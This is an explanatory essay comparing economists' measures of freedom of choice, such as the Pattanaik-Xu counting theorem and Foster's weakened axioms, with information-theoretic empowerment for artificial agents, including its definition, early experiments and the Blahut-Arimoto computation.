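# Counting options: measures of freedom of choice compared with information-theoretic empowerment

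## What are an opportunity set and a communication channel?

A measure of freedom of choice is meant to describe exactly how much choice a person has in a given situation. It could be used to decide, for example, whether someone who can enter any of five occupations is freer than someone who can enter any of three, and whether the answer changes if the three are good occupations and the five are not. Economists and philosophers have worked on such measures since about 1990, and most of the measures start from a list of the person's options. In 2005, researchers working on robots and other artificial agents took up a similar problem. They wanted to measure how much an agent can bring about in its surroundings, whatever its task. They adopted a measure from information theory, the branch of mathematics engineers use to calculate how much information a telephone line can carry, and named it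 empowerment.

Neither measure, in its simplest form, considers what the person wants. The economists deliberately left preferences out because they wanted to distinguish freedom from getting what one wants, and the robotics researchers did so because they needed a measure that works before anyone has given the agent a task. Leaving preferences out also causes many of the problems with counting options, which raises the question of whether empowerment has the same flaws.

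### Opportunity sets and freedom rankings

An opportunity set is the set of options from which a person can choose exactly one. A restaurant menu is an example if the guest will order a single dish, and some economists call any opportunity set a "menu". In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) distinguish opportunity sets from two other kinds of set that can be written the same way. In one, the members are all obtained together, like the students a college admits. In the other, the members are possible outcomes, and chance selects one.

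A freedom ranking is a relation R between opportunity sets, where A R B means that set A offers at least as much freedom of choice as set B. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) initially requires only that every set offer at least as much freedom as itself and that if A R B and B R C, then A R C. He does not require R to rank every pair of sets.

The most cautious freedom ranking uses inclusion, so A offers at least as much freedom as B only if A contains every option in B. By this rule, {tea, coffee} offers at least as much freedom as {tea}, but {tea} and {coffee, juice} are unranked because neither contains the other. The cardinality ranking orders opportunity sets by their number of options, so it can compare any two sets and places {coffee, juice} above {tea}. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived it from three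 simple axioms, and economists have argued about the result ever since. The indirect utility ranking compares only the best option in each set under one given preference, so for someone who likes tea best, {tea} ranks above {coffee, juice}. Foster objects that inclusion leaves far too many sets unranked and that counting is arbitrary.

The disagreement appears with as few as two options. Suppose a person prefers x to y. If only the final choice matters, {x, y} ranks equal to {x}, and both rank above {y}. If the person also cares about having a choice, {x, y} ranks above {x}, which ranks above {y}. If we compare freedom alone, {x, y} ranks above both single-option sets, which rank equally because a person who can have only x is exactly as free as one who can have only y, even though x is the better option. Barberà and colleagues treat all three rankings as reasonable answers to different questions.

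A freedom ranking also leaves out how the choice is made. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate who has just become a teacher. Her society may have already ruled out civil engineering, the job she preferred, as unsuitable for women. A village chieftain may have pressed his own preferences on her, or an official may have made the decision in her name. Foster counts all of these as defects in the process of choosing, which he distinguishes from opportunity. Freedom rankings compare the opportunities that different sets offer, on the assumption that the person chooses freely from the set.

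Both the economists' and the robot researchers' measures concern what somebody is able to do, rather than freedom in the sense of being left alone. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, a lecture to the European Economic Association, contrasts "negative" freedom, the absence of restraints imposed by other people or the state, with "positive" freedom, which is what a person can actually do or achieve. Someone who goes hungry because wages are low may have complete negative freedom. The economist Frank Knight thought it a misuse of words to call this a loss of freedom and preferred to call it a loss of power. Sen replies that the word matters little as long as the thing is given the weight it deserves. On that view, it also matters little that economists speak of freedom where the robot researchers speak of empowerment.

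### Why having options might matter

Options have instrumental value when they help a person get what they want. They have intrinsic value if having a choice is worth something in itself, even when the extra options don't change the outcome.

Standard economics recognises only the instrumental value of choice. Sen illustrates this with a consumer's budget set, which contains every bundle of goods that the consumer can afford. If every bundle were removed except the one that the consumer would have bought anyway, the consumer would have no choice left but, on the instrumental view, would be exactly as well off as before. Sen says that this conclusion needs an argument, though he does not call it absurd. He notes that the dispute divides both supporters of markets and socialists. Milton Friedman defended free markets chiefly for what they produce, while James Buchanan thought that no general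 defence of democratic procedures could rest on their results. Among socialists, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner justified individual freedoms by their effects on the allocation of resources, while Karl Marx valued them for their own sake.

Sen also warns against confusing how much freedom a person has with how much that freedom contributes to the person's well-being or to the good of society. An economist may hold that the consumer with one remaining bundle has lost nothing of value, but it does not follow that the consumer has lost no freedom. A measure of freedom of choice covers only how much freedom a person has, so one can accept it without believing that more freedom is always better.

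Extra options can also be valuable because people do not always know what they will want later, and a larger set protects them if they change their minds. This value is still instrumental, but it makes intrinsic value hard to detect, because a person who asks for more options may only want that protection.

Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023), in *Freedom Counts*, surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries to test whether people value freedom of choice intrinsically. Participants compared 15 pairs of opportunity sets for choosing a hospital and said which set in each pair gave more freedom of choice, which contained the best option, and which was better overall. Sometimes a participant found more freedom in one set but an option at least as good in the other. Participants who then called the freer set better overall had put a value on freedom that the best option cannot explain. Over 80% did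 so at least once, but the more informative figure is that participants did so in 48% of such cases. The journal version, *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025), makes clear that participants answered as spectators, so the results concern people's judgements about opportunity sets, not how they behave when the choice is their own.

Freundt and Herz (2025), in *A cross-country study of preferences for choice autonomy*, came closer to measuring behaviour. They tested whether people in nine countries prefer to make a choice themselves when doing so brings no practical benefit, and found that many do. They also found stark differences between countries, whereas Ferreira and colleagues found strikingly similar results everywhere. These findings need not conflict, because people can want to make a choice themselves without thinking a longer menu is better than a shorter one. Together,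 the two studies make it hard to dismiss the intrinsic value of choice as a philosopher's invention. Ferreira and colleagues' survey also bears on measurement, because a large majority of participants answered as if they were counting options when asked only about freedom.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Information theory begins with uncertainty. The entropy of a random variable X is its average uncertainty, in bits:

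H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that X takes the value x, and the sum runs over all possible values. For a fair coin, each side contributes ½ × 1 bit, for a total of 1 bit. Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits, and N equally likely outcomes have log₂ N bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is rarely wrong, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

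Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The last term is the entropy that remains in Y once X is known, averaged over the values of X. Exchanging X and Y gives the same mutual information.

A communication channel is anything that turns an input into an output with fixed probabilities. To describe one, it is enough to give the probability p(y | x) of each output y for each input x. Mutual information depends on these probabilities, but it also depends on how often the sender uses each input, and that is a fact about the sender. Engineers who want a figure for the channel alone therefore take the most favourable case. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any distribution over inputs can produce:

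C = max I(X; Y), over all distributions p(x)

Suppose a box has two buttons and two lamps, and every press lights exactly one lamp. The button is the input X and the lamp is the output Y. If the wiring is perfect, the left button always lights the left lamp and the right button always lights the right lamp. When somebody presses each button half of the time, the entropy of the lamp is 1 bit. Knowing the button leaves no uncertainty about the lamp, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. No other pattern of pressing gives more, so the capacity is 1 bit. If a person presses the left button nine times in ten, the mutual information is only 0.47 bits, and if they never press the right button, it is zero. The capacity is still 1 bit in both cases, because it depends on the box and not on how a person uses it.

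Now suppose the wiring is random, so that each press lights either lamp with equal probability. The entropy of the lamp is again 1 bit, but knowing which button was pressed does not reduce it. The mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits however often each button is pressed, so the capacity is 0. If the wiring instead lights the intended lamp nine times in ten and the wrong one otherwise, the capacity is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

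The box has two buttons whether the wiring is perfect or random, so counting buttons gives the same answer in both cases. If an electrician crosses the wires so that each button reliably lights the other lamp, the capacity remains 1 bit, because capacity depends on whether different inputs lead to different outputs, not on which input leads to which output.

### From actions to future states

To apply this to an agent, researchers describe the world as a set of states. A state describes everything in the model at one moment; for the box, it is which lamp is on. At each step the agent takes an action, and a transition probability p(s′ | s, a) gives the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. For a fixed current state, these probabilities form a channel with the action as input and the next state as output.

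A channel can also cover several steps, with a sequence of actions as the input and the state in which the sequence ends as the output. Suppose each button of the perfectly wired box lights its own lamp and turns off the other. Two presses make four possible sequences, but only the last press determines the end state, so there are two possible end states and the capacity is still 1 bit. Empowerment is the capacity of such a channel, from an agent's actions over a given number of steps to the states that follow.

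Other agents affect a person's channel through the transition probabilities. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, model a human and a robot who act at the same moment, so the next state depends on both. They derive the human's own channel by averaging over what the robot is likely to do in each state. The channel therefore depends on the robot's behaviour, and a robot that blocks the human's actions lowers its capacity.

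### The faults of counting

Empowerment resembles option counting because it grew out of a count of options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, present it as a generalised form of "mobility", the number of moves open to a player in a board game such as Othello. They drew on board games rather than welfare economics, and research on empowerment has remained mostly separate from welfare economics since.

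There are exceptions. In *Measuring Freedom in Games*, Rommeswinkel (2021) started from the economists' axioms and arrived at the mutual information between players' strategies and outcomes as a measure of freedom. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) started from the aim of building AI systems that protect people's power, and they draw on Sen and on axioms in the style of social choice theory to define that power. They object that empowerment has no clear meaning in terms of attaining goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise describe goals as "completely absent" from it.

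Economists have met that sort of objection before. Channel capacity does improve on a bare count in one respect, since the randomly wired box scores zero and not two. Whether it escapes the better-known faults of counting is much less obvious, and there are four of them to test:

- Counting ignores quality, so that a menu with one rotten apple offers as much freedom as a menu with one good apple.
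- It credits trivial variants, so that a second, nearly identical brand of the same soap adds as much as a doctor's appointment would.
- It depends on how somebody describes the options, since "going for a walk" is one option or a dozen according to whether one lists the routes.
- It ignores other people, although what a person can get often depends on what others choose at the same time.

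## Why do three simple axioms lead to counting?

Pattanaik and Xu proved that anyone who accepts three modest requirements on a freedom ranking must also accept the cardinality ranking. A critic of counting therefore has to say which requirement is wrong, and economists disagree about which one it is.

### The three axioms

The theorem ranks all the opportunity sets that a finite list of options allows, and A R B has the same meaning as before. When A R B and B R A both hold, the two sets offer equal freedom, or A I B for short. When only A R B holds, A offers strictly more freedom, or A P B. The ranking must be transitive, so that if A R B and B R C, then A R C. The three axioms are:

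- Indifference between no-choice situations: for all options x and y, {x} I {y}.
- Strict monotonicity: for all distinct options x and y, {x, y} P {x}.
- Independence: for all sets A and B and any option z in neither of them, A R B if and only if A ∪ {z} R B ∪ {z}. Here A ∪ {z} is the set A plus the option z.

Indifference between no-choice situations rests on the idea that a person with only one option has no choice, whatever that option is. Two people with one option each therefore have the same amount of choice. The economists Peter Jones and Robert Sugden introduced this axiom nearly a decade before Pattanaik and Xu, who did not know of their work.

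Strict monotonicity requires that adding any second option to a one-option set increases freedom of choice, however poor the new option is. This makes the axiom less mild than it looks, even though it applies only to one-option sets.

Independence is based on the idea that a new option contributes the same to any set it joins. Suppose a café that sells tea and coffee offers more choice than one that sells only milk. If both start selling juice, the first café should still offer more. The axiom also applies in reverse, so if both cafés already sell juice and then both stop, the comparison should not change. The adding and removing halves of the axiom have very different consequences.

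### How the proof works

Suppose one café offers tea, coffee and juice, while another offers milk and water. The menus have nothing in common, and no axiom compares a three-option set with a two-option set directly. The axioms still settle the matter in five steps:

1. {tea, coffee} P {tea}, by strict monotonicity.
2. {tea, coffee, juice} P {tea, juice}, because independence lets us add juice to both sides of step 1.
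3. {tea, juice} I {milk, juice}, because {tea} I {milk} by indifference between no-choice situations, and we can again add juice to both sides.
4. {milk, juice} I {milk, water}, because {juice} I {water}, and we can add milk to both sides.
5. {tea, coffee, juice} P {milk, water}, by transitivity from steps 2, 3 and 4.

Steps 1 and 2 show that an extra option increases freedom in a larger set too, and steps 3 and 4 swap one option for another without changing the amount of freedom. Foster's short proof of the theorem generalises both arguments to sets of any size.

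Swapping one option for another doesn't change how much freedom a set offers. If we replace an option x in any set A with an option y from outside it, we can start from {x} I {y} and add the other members of A to both sides, one at a time. This gives a tie between the original set and the altered one. Repeated swaps can turn any set into any other set of the same size, so all sets of the same size offer equal freedom.

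Under these axioms, a set always offers more freedom than any smaller set it contains. For any option x in a set A and any option y outside it, strict monotonicity gives {x, y} P {x}. Adding the other members of A to both sides gives A ∪ {y} P A. Repeating this step extends the result to any number of added options.

Now let A be any set with more options than B, and let C be a subset of A with as many options as B. Then A P C, because C is only part of A, and C I B, because they are the same size. By transitivity, A P B. Larger sets therefore rank above smaller ones and sets of equal size tie, which is the cardinality ranking. This ranking also satisfies all three axioms, because every one-option set has a count of one, two is more than one, and adding one to each of two counts leaves their order unchanged.

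None of the axioms requires every pair of sets to be comparable, but the theorem shows that together they rank every pair. This is largely due to the axiom of indifference between no-choice situations. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) observes in *Freedom of Choice: A Comparison of Different Rankings of Opportunity Sets* that ranking by inclusion also satisfies strict monotonicity and independence. However, it leaves {tea} and {coffee} unranked, so it fails indifference between no-choice situations.

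### An unwelcome result

Pattanaik and Xu described their axioms as plausible but called the counting principle that follows from them "naive". According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, they regarded the result as a kind of impossibility theorem, showing that no sensible ranking could satisfy all three axioms and that at least one had to be dropped or weakened.

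Pattanaik and Xu suspected that the independence axiom was at fault, because it ignores how similar the options are. A red car adds less freedom to a choice that already includes a blue car than to one that includes only a train. Sen instead blamed the axiom of indifference between no-choice situations, because it ranks all single-option sets equally, whether the option is good or bad.

Ordinary people seem less troubled by counting, since most participants in the survey by Ferreira and colleagues judged freedom as if they were counting options. But when they were asked which set was better overall, the rules that best fitted their answers, out of the 23 tested, were most often ones that include the quality of the options. The participants compared short lists of hospitals, so their answers do not show that they would count brands of soap the same way. The answers suggest that counting is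 a fairly natural way to judge freedom, and that people switch to other criteria when asked about value.

### What happens when the axioms are weaker

Foster weakened the axioms one at a time and worked out which rankings each weaker set allows. He began with strict monotonicity, which is easy to doubt because it requires that adding even a worthless option increases freedom. Few people would object to the weaker axiom that adding an option to a one-option set never reduces freedom ({x, y} R {x}).

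Even with the weaker version, only the cardinality ranking and total indifference, which treats all sets as equally free, satisfy the axioms. {tea, coffee} must either offer more freedom than {tea} or tie with it. All one-option sets tie with one another, and so do all two-option sets, so if a second option increases freedom in one case, it does so in every case, and the original theorem applies. If {tea, coffee} ties with {tea}, adding further options to both sets shows that three options tie with two, four with three, and so on until every set ties with every other.

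Making monotonicity strict therefore excludes only total indifference. Some form of monotonicity is still necessary to give the ranking a direction. Foster points out that if we required only that one-option and two-option sets be comparable, a third ranking would be possible, in which sets with fewer options offer more freedom.

He then kept only the adding half of independence, which he calls semi-independence: if A R B, then A ∪ {z} R B ∪ {z}. He regards this as fundamental to any notion of freedom, since giving two people the same extra option should not reverse their positions. The removing half is more doubtful. Suppose one traveller has two hotels to choose from and another has one. If a booking site offers both travellers the same hundred additional hotels, someone might reasonably judge that they are now equally free. Full independence rules this out, because removing the hundred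 hotels would then have to leave the travellers equally free, which they were not at the start.

With weak monotonicity, semi-independence and indifference between no-choice situations, the remaining rankings are those that count options up to some number k and then stop. Foster calls them censored cardinality rankings. If the whole list contains four options, there are four such rankings, and they give sets the following scores:

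| Options in the set | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Setting k to 1 gives total indifference, and setting it to the length of the whole list gives the ordinary cardinality ranking. Under the rankings in between, additional options add to freedom only until the person has enough of them.

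No other pattern is possible. The swapping argument uses only the adding half of independence, so sets of the same size still tie, and monotonicity ensures that larger sets never offer less freedom. Suppose that one more option makes no difference at some size, for example that a set of three ties with a set of four that contains it. Adding the same new option to both sets produces a tie between four and five, then between five and six, and so on, so no larger set offers more freedom than a set of three.

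Restoring strict monotonicity removes only the ranking with k = 1. Restoring full independence removes the rankings in between and leaves counting and total indifference. Either way, a set's position depends only on its size. Someone who objects to counting because it ignores the difference between a job and a jail sentence would have the same objection to a ranking that stops counting at three options. Foster concludes that indifference between no-choice situations is the key axiom, because he can weaken both of the others and still get rankings based only on the number of options.

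### Counting as a sum with equal weights

Foster also rewrites the theorem in a form that makes the role of each axiom easier to see. Put the options in a fixed order, such as tea, coffee, juice, and represent a set by writing 1 for each option it contains and 0 for each it lacks. The set {tea, juice} becomes (1, 0, 1). If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the three entries, a general way to score the set is to give each option a weight and add up the weights of the options present:

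score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

Independence corresponds to assuming that an option adds the same amount to a set's score whatever else is in the set. Strict monotonicity makes each contribution positive, and indifference between no-choice situations makes all the contributions equal. If we set each contribution to 1, the score is the number of options. Economists call this an unweighted additive representation, and Foster notes that they would find the theorem quite natural if they assumed from the start that every pair of sets was comparable.

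Without indifference between no-choice situations, options can have different weights. Klemisch-Ahlert shows that any positive weights produce a ranking that satisfies strict monotonicity and independence, but the ranking matches counting only if all the weights are equal. If tea has a weight of 3 and coffee and juice each have a weight of 1, then {tea} scores 3 and ranks above {coffee, juice}, which scores 2. She suggests low weights for options that are unacceptable on fundamental grounds such as human rights. The two remaining axioms don't determine the weights, however, so they allow many rankings instead of one.

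Writing sets as ones and zeros also reveals an unstated assumption that each option is either fully available or not available at all. Foster conjectures that a similar sum could represent sets to which options belong only to some degree, but he leaves the proof to others. He also cites the economist Walter Bossert, who pointed out that the theorem assumes people always get the option they choose. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a button that lights the intended lamp only nine times in ten, which is a routine case for channel capacity.

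### Counting when nothing else is known

Foster explains indifference between no-choice situations as the position of an observer who has almost no information. An observer who can tell two options apart but knows nothing else about them has no basis for ranking one single-option set above another. The observer can count all the options, count them up to a limit, or declare every set equal. Foster agrees that these rankings ignore other things that matter to freedom, but he thinks this criticism is weak if the observer has no access to those things. When the person's preferences are known, he argues, supporters of the axiom must explain why a measure of freedom should disregard them.

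One possible reply is van Hees's view that preferences help determine how valuable a person's freedom is but are not needed to determine how much freedom the person has. Someone who agrees can accept the axiom even with full knowledge of the options, because a person with only one option has no choice, however good or bad that option is.

This defence makes independence harder to accept. Even if two people equally lack choice, the same new option may not give them equal amounts of choice, because it might be very like what one of them already has and quite unlike what the other has. Pattanaik and Xu make this kind of objection to independence, and it applies to the half of the axiom about adding options, which Foster considers beyond dispute. His verdict that indifference between no-choice situations is the key axiom therefore depends on treating the options as indistinguishable. Van Hees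 brings out the same assumption by rewriting independence to take account of how alike the options are. He proves that counting satisfies the new axiom only if all options are equally unlike one another.

Ignorance can also justify counting without the axioms. In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2025) study voting rules and other procedures that turn several people's reported preferences into an outcome, and in which nobody gains by misreporting. A person's menu is the set of outcomes they can bring about by changing their own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. Basteck and Lojkine measure freedom by counting the outcomes on this menu, and note that the same three axioms characterise their count. In a vote between Yes and No, for example, a voter's menu has two outcomes if their vote is decisive and one if it is not.

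They count two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference the person might have. This removes some meaningless duplicates, but outcomes still count separately if even one possible preference distinguishes them.

Basteck and Lojkine then suppose that every strict order of preference over the outcomes is equally likely. A person's chance of getting their favourite outcome is then the number of outcomes on the menu divided by the total number of outcomes. If there are twelve outcomes, a menu of three gives a chance of one in four, and a menu of six gives one in two. So when nothing is known about a person's preferences, the value of a menu is proportional to the number of outcomes on it. This no longer holds if an observer knows that some preferences are more likely than others, for example that hardly anyone's favourite fruit is a rotten apple.

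## How is empowerment defined and computed?

Basteck and Lojkine justified counting outcomes by assuming an observer who knows nothing about what a person wants. Twenty years earlier, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) faced a similar problem with robots when they introduced empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. Engineers usually direct an artificial agent with a utility function, which scores situations by how well they serve a task, and they have to write a new one for every task. Klyubin et al. looked for a score that would work for any agent in any surroundings, including one with no task yet.

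A bacterium surrounded by sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money in the bank can each do more than others of their kind. Klyubin and colleagues therefore proposed the rule "everything else being equal, keep your options open" for an agent that doesn't know what to aim for.

Klyubin and colleagues were also thinking about biology. Natural selection corrects mistakes largely through death, which comes too late to help the animal that made them. A general drive towards having options might guide the animal sooner. By 2008 they thought it unlikely that any organism measures its own empowerment, but they suggested that evolution might still produce behaviour that roughly maximises it.

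### The formula

Suppose an agent starts in state s and carries out n actions, A₁ to Aₙ, and Sₙ is the state that follows the last one. Its n-step empowerment is

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s), over all distributions p(a₁, …, aₙ)

Empowerment is a channel capacity whose input is a sequence of actions and whose output is the end state. It leaves out any variety in the end state that the agent did not cause, because mutual information subtracts the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a television showing white noise. An agent that sought only varied futures would watch it forever, but the noise adds nothing to empowerment unless the agent can control the pixels.

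In the original version, the output is the agent's sensor reading after n steps, so influence that the agent cannot perceive doesn't count. Much of the later work uses the state itself, which gives the same result if the sensor shows the full state. The designer also has to choose the horizon n. Anything the agent could reach only after more than n steps doesn't affect the score.

### The first experiments

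Klyubin and colleagues first tried the measure on an endless grid, where an agent could move to one of four neighbouring cells or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, wherever it starts. They then added a box without changing the formula. A box that the agent could not move blocked some routes and lowered empowerment nearby, to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent could push raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now control the box's final position as well as its own. If the agent's sensor readings did not include the position of the pushable box, empowerment went back to 5.93 bits everywhere.

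In a maze of 100 cells, ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits. It was generally highest in cells with a short average distance to the rest of the maze, where a person would want to wait if they might have to go anywhere in it.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, used the measure to design an agent's body. They evolved simulated sensors for an agent near a signal source, keeping those that gave the highest four-step empowerment. Close to the source, the best sensors were clusters of detectors that roughly indicated the agent's position. Further away, the best sensors were arcs that indicated only the direction of the source, because the agent could change little else in four steps.

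The best-known early experiment, from 2008, used a pole hinged to the top of a cart. The agent could only push the cart left or right with a fixed force. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment over the 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes, with the pole's final angle as the output. Beyond a critical angle, the pole falls whatever the agent does, and empowerment is zero. They then had a controller choose, at every step, the push that led to the state with the highest empowerment. The controller balanced the pole without being given that task.

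A pole that was leaning but swinging back towards the vertical had up to 0.07 bits more empowerment than an upright one, but the agent could not reach and hold such states by its own pushes. Klyubin and colleagues also concede that someone might want the pole to fall to the right, which would make balancing it the wrong behaviour. They reply that an agent with an upright pole can easily drop it to the right, while an agent with a fallen pole cannot raise it again. This is a good argument for waiting in a highly empowered state while the goal is unknown, but a weaker one for staying there once the goal is known.

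### A score for the state, not a forecast

The maximum in the formula ranges over everything the agent could do, however unlikely. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly note that when the agent is a person, the distribution that achieves the maximum is used to score a state, not to predict what the person will do.

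An artificial agent need not choose its actions from the distribution used to calculate its empowerment. The agents in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) used one distribution over action sequences to calculate empowerment and a separate policy, or rule for choosing actions, to act. The simplest policy picks the action that leads to the highest expected empowerment, as the pole-balancing controller did. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) accordingly treats empowerment as a property of the environment's structure that does not depend on the agent's current policy.

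We can also calculate the mutual information for the agent's actual behaviour instead of maximising it. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call the result "effective empowerment" and the maximum "potential empowerment". A hiker standing on a peak has high potential empowerment because many trails lead down. Hikers who set off down different trails, each as intended, show high effective empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the mutual information that an agent's own policy achieves "on-policy empowerment", and notes that it can never exceed the maximum.

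### Plans, reactions and trajectories

The original formula assumes open-loop control, in which the agent commits to all n actions in advance. Under closed-loop control, the agent observes each new state before choosing the next action.

The difference can be large. Suppose the box with two buttons and two lamps rewires itself at random before each press. An indicator shows whether the wires are straight or crossed, and goes out when somebody presses a button. A person who chooses a button before seeing the indicator is equally likely to light either lamp, so the capacity from buttons to lamps is 0 bits. A person who checks the indicator first can light whichever lamp they want. If the input is the person's policy ("make the left lamp light" or "make the right lamp light"), the capacity is 1 bit.

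Researchers can also change what counts as the output. Two presses of the perfectly wired box had a capacity of only 1 bit because the output was just the end state. If we record which lamp was on after each press, all four sequences leave different records and the capacity is 2 bits. In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues allowed for a sequence of sensor readings as the output, but used only the final one for simplicity.

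Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let the human react to events, and they count every state along the way. At each step they measure how much the actions so far reveal about the new state, given all the earlier states, and they add up the results to get the "directed information". Its maximum is at least as large as open-loop, end-state empowerment and at most T log₂ N bits for T steps with N actions each. Switching to this version therefore never lowers a person's empowerment, though it may change which of two situations ranks higher.

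### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

The formula calls for the best of infinitely many distributions over actions. For finite lists of action sequences and end states, a method that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972 finds it by adjusting the probabilities repeatedly. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, set out the steps for empowerment. With logarithms to base 2, they are:

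1. Give every action sequence a the same probability p(a).
2. Calculate how likely each end state is overall: p(s′) = Σ p(a) p(s′ | a).
3. For each sequence, calculate how much its results differ from that overall pattern: d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)].
4. Average the values d(a), using the current probabilities as weights. The result is the current mutual information.
5. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then divide by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1.
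6. Return to step 2, and stop when the mutual information hardly changes.

Step 5 raises the probability of sequences with distinctive results and lowers the probability of sequences whose results many others also produce. At the maximum, every sequence with nonzero probability has the same d(a), which is the capacity.

Take first the box whose buttons each light the intended lamp nine times in ten. Both buttons start with probability 0.5, so each lamp is on half of the time. For either button,

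d = 0.9 log₂ (0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1 / 0.5) = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53

The two values are equal, so step 5 changes nothing. The capacity is 0.53 bits, and the algorithm finds it in a single round.

Now suppose that one button always lights the left lamp, while the other lights either lamp with probability one half. With equal probabilities, the left lamp comes on 75% of the time and the right lamp 25%. For the sure button, d is log₂ (1 / 0.75), or 0.415. For the noisy button, it is ½ log₂ (0.5 / 0.75) + ½ log₂ (0.5 / 0.25), or 0.208. Step 5 therefore moves some probability to the sure button, and the later rounds continue in the same direction:

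| Round | Probability of noisy button | d, sure button | d, noisy button | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The capacity is 0.32 bits, reached by pressing the noisy button 40% of the time. The noisy button is used this often because only it can light the right lamp, even though half of its presses light the left one.

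Equal probabilities would have given nearly the same answer here, but they can also give a value far below the maximum. Jung and colleagues give the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks all 100 equally often, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, because the end state is almost always the same. The algorithm assigns half of the probability to the one unusual action and computes 1 bit, the correct value for two fully controllable outcomes.

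Long horizons produce the same problem. In another of their examples, the agent starts with two distinct options, but as sequences get longer, a growing share of them end in a state it cannot leave. If all sequences are equally likely, the effective number of outcomes falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five steps. The maximum stays at 2 because the agent can avoid the sequences that end in that state.

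### Large and continuous problems

The algorithm needs the probability of every end state after every sequence of actions. An agent with six actions has 216 sequences of three steps and about 60 million sequences of ten, and in Jung and colleagues' version the computation in each round grows with the square of that number. The number of states can also be very large. If the agent sees the world as a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible pictures.

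In a continuous world, where positions and speeds can take any value, the sums in steps 2 and 3 become integrals. Jung and colleagues estimated these from random samples. They also had the agent learn the transition probabilities from the moves it had observed, instead of assuming they were already known. Even with a perfect model, if the world has no chance in it, two different pushes nearly always lead to slightly different positions, so every action counts as fully distinct and empowerment is at its maximum everywhere. Jung and colleagues added a little random noise to prevent this.

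Tiomkin and colleagues avoid sampling by assuming that the agent's pushes and the noise are both small. The effect of a push is then approximately proportional to its size, and computing empowerment reduces to finding the capacity of a channel with Gaussian noise, which has a known solution. They use this method to balance a pendulum without any reward. It isn't suitable for agents whose actions have large or abrupt effects, such as opening a door.

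Mohamed and Rezende took a more general approach, which most recent work follows in some form. They train a neural network, the decoder, to guess which actions the agent took from the states before and after. If q(a | s, s′) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the true actions, then

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(a | s, s′)

The two sides are equal when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right, and any error lowers the right-hand side. Researchers call the right-hand side a variational lower bound. For the box that works nine times in ten, with each button pressed half of the time, a decoder that is 90% sure that the lit lamp matches the button gives the correct 0.53 bits. One that is only 80% sure gives 0.48 bits, and one that always guesses 50–50 gives zero. By alternately training the decoder and adjusting the distribution over actions, researchers can raise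 the bound towards the capacity without listing all the states.

Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates with exact values in worlds of at most 400 states. The most empowered locations were the same under both methods, and in a world with two rooms the correlation was almost perfect. In larger worlds no exact value is available, so a low estimate could mean either that the agent has little control or that the decoder is poor.

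### Estimates in 2025 and 2026

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed action sequences with skills, which are closed-loop policies that each have a label. A network predicts the label from the starting state and a later one. If the network can tell many skills apart, the agent must be able to bring about many different futures from that starting state, so the network's success gives an approximate lower bound on potential empowerment. A second policy then learns to reach states where this estimate is high.

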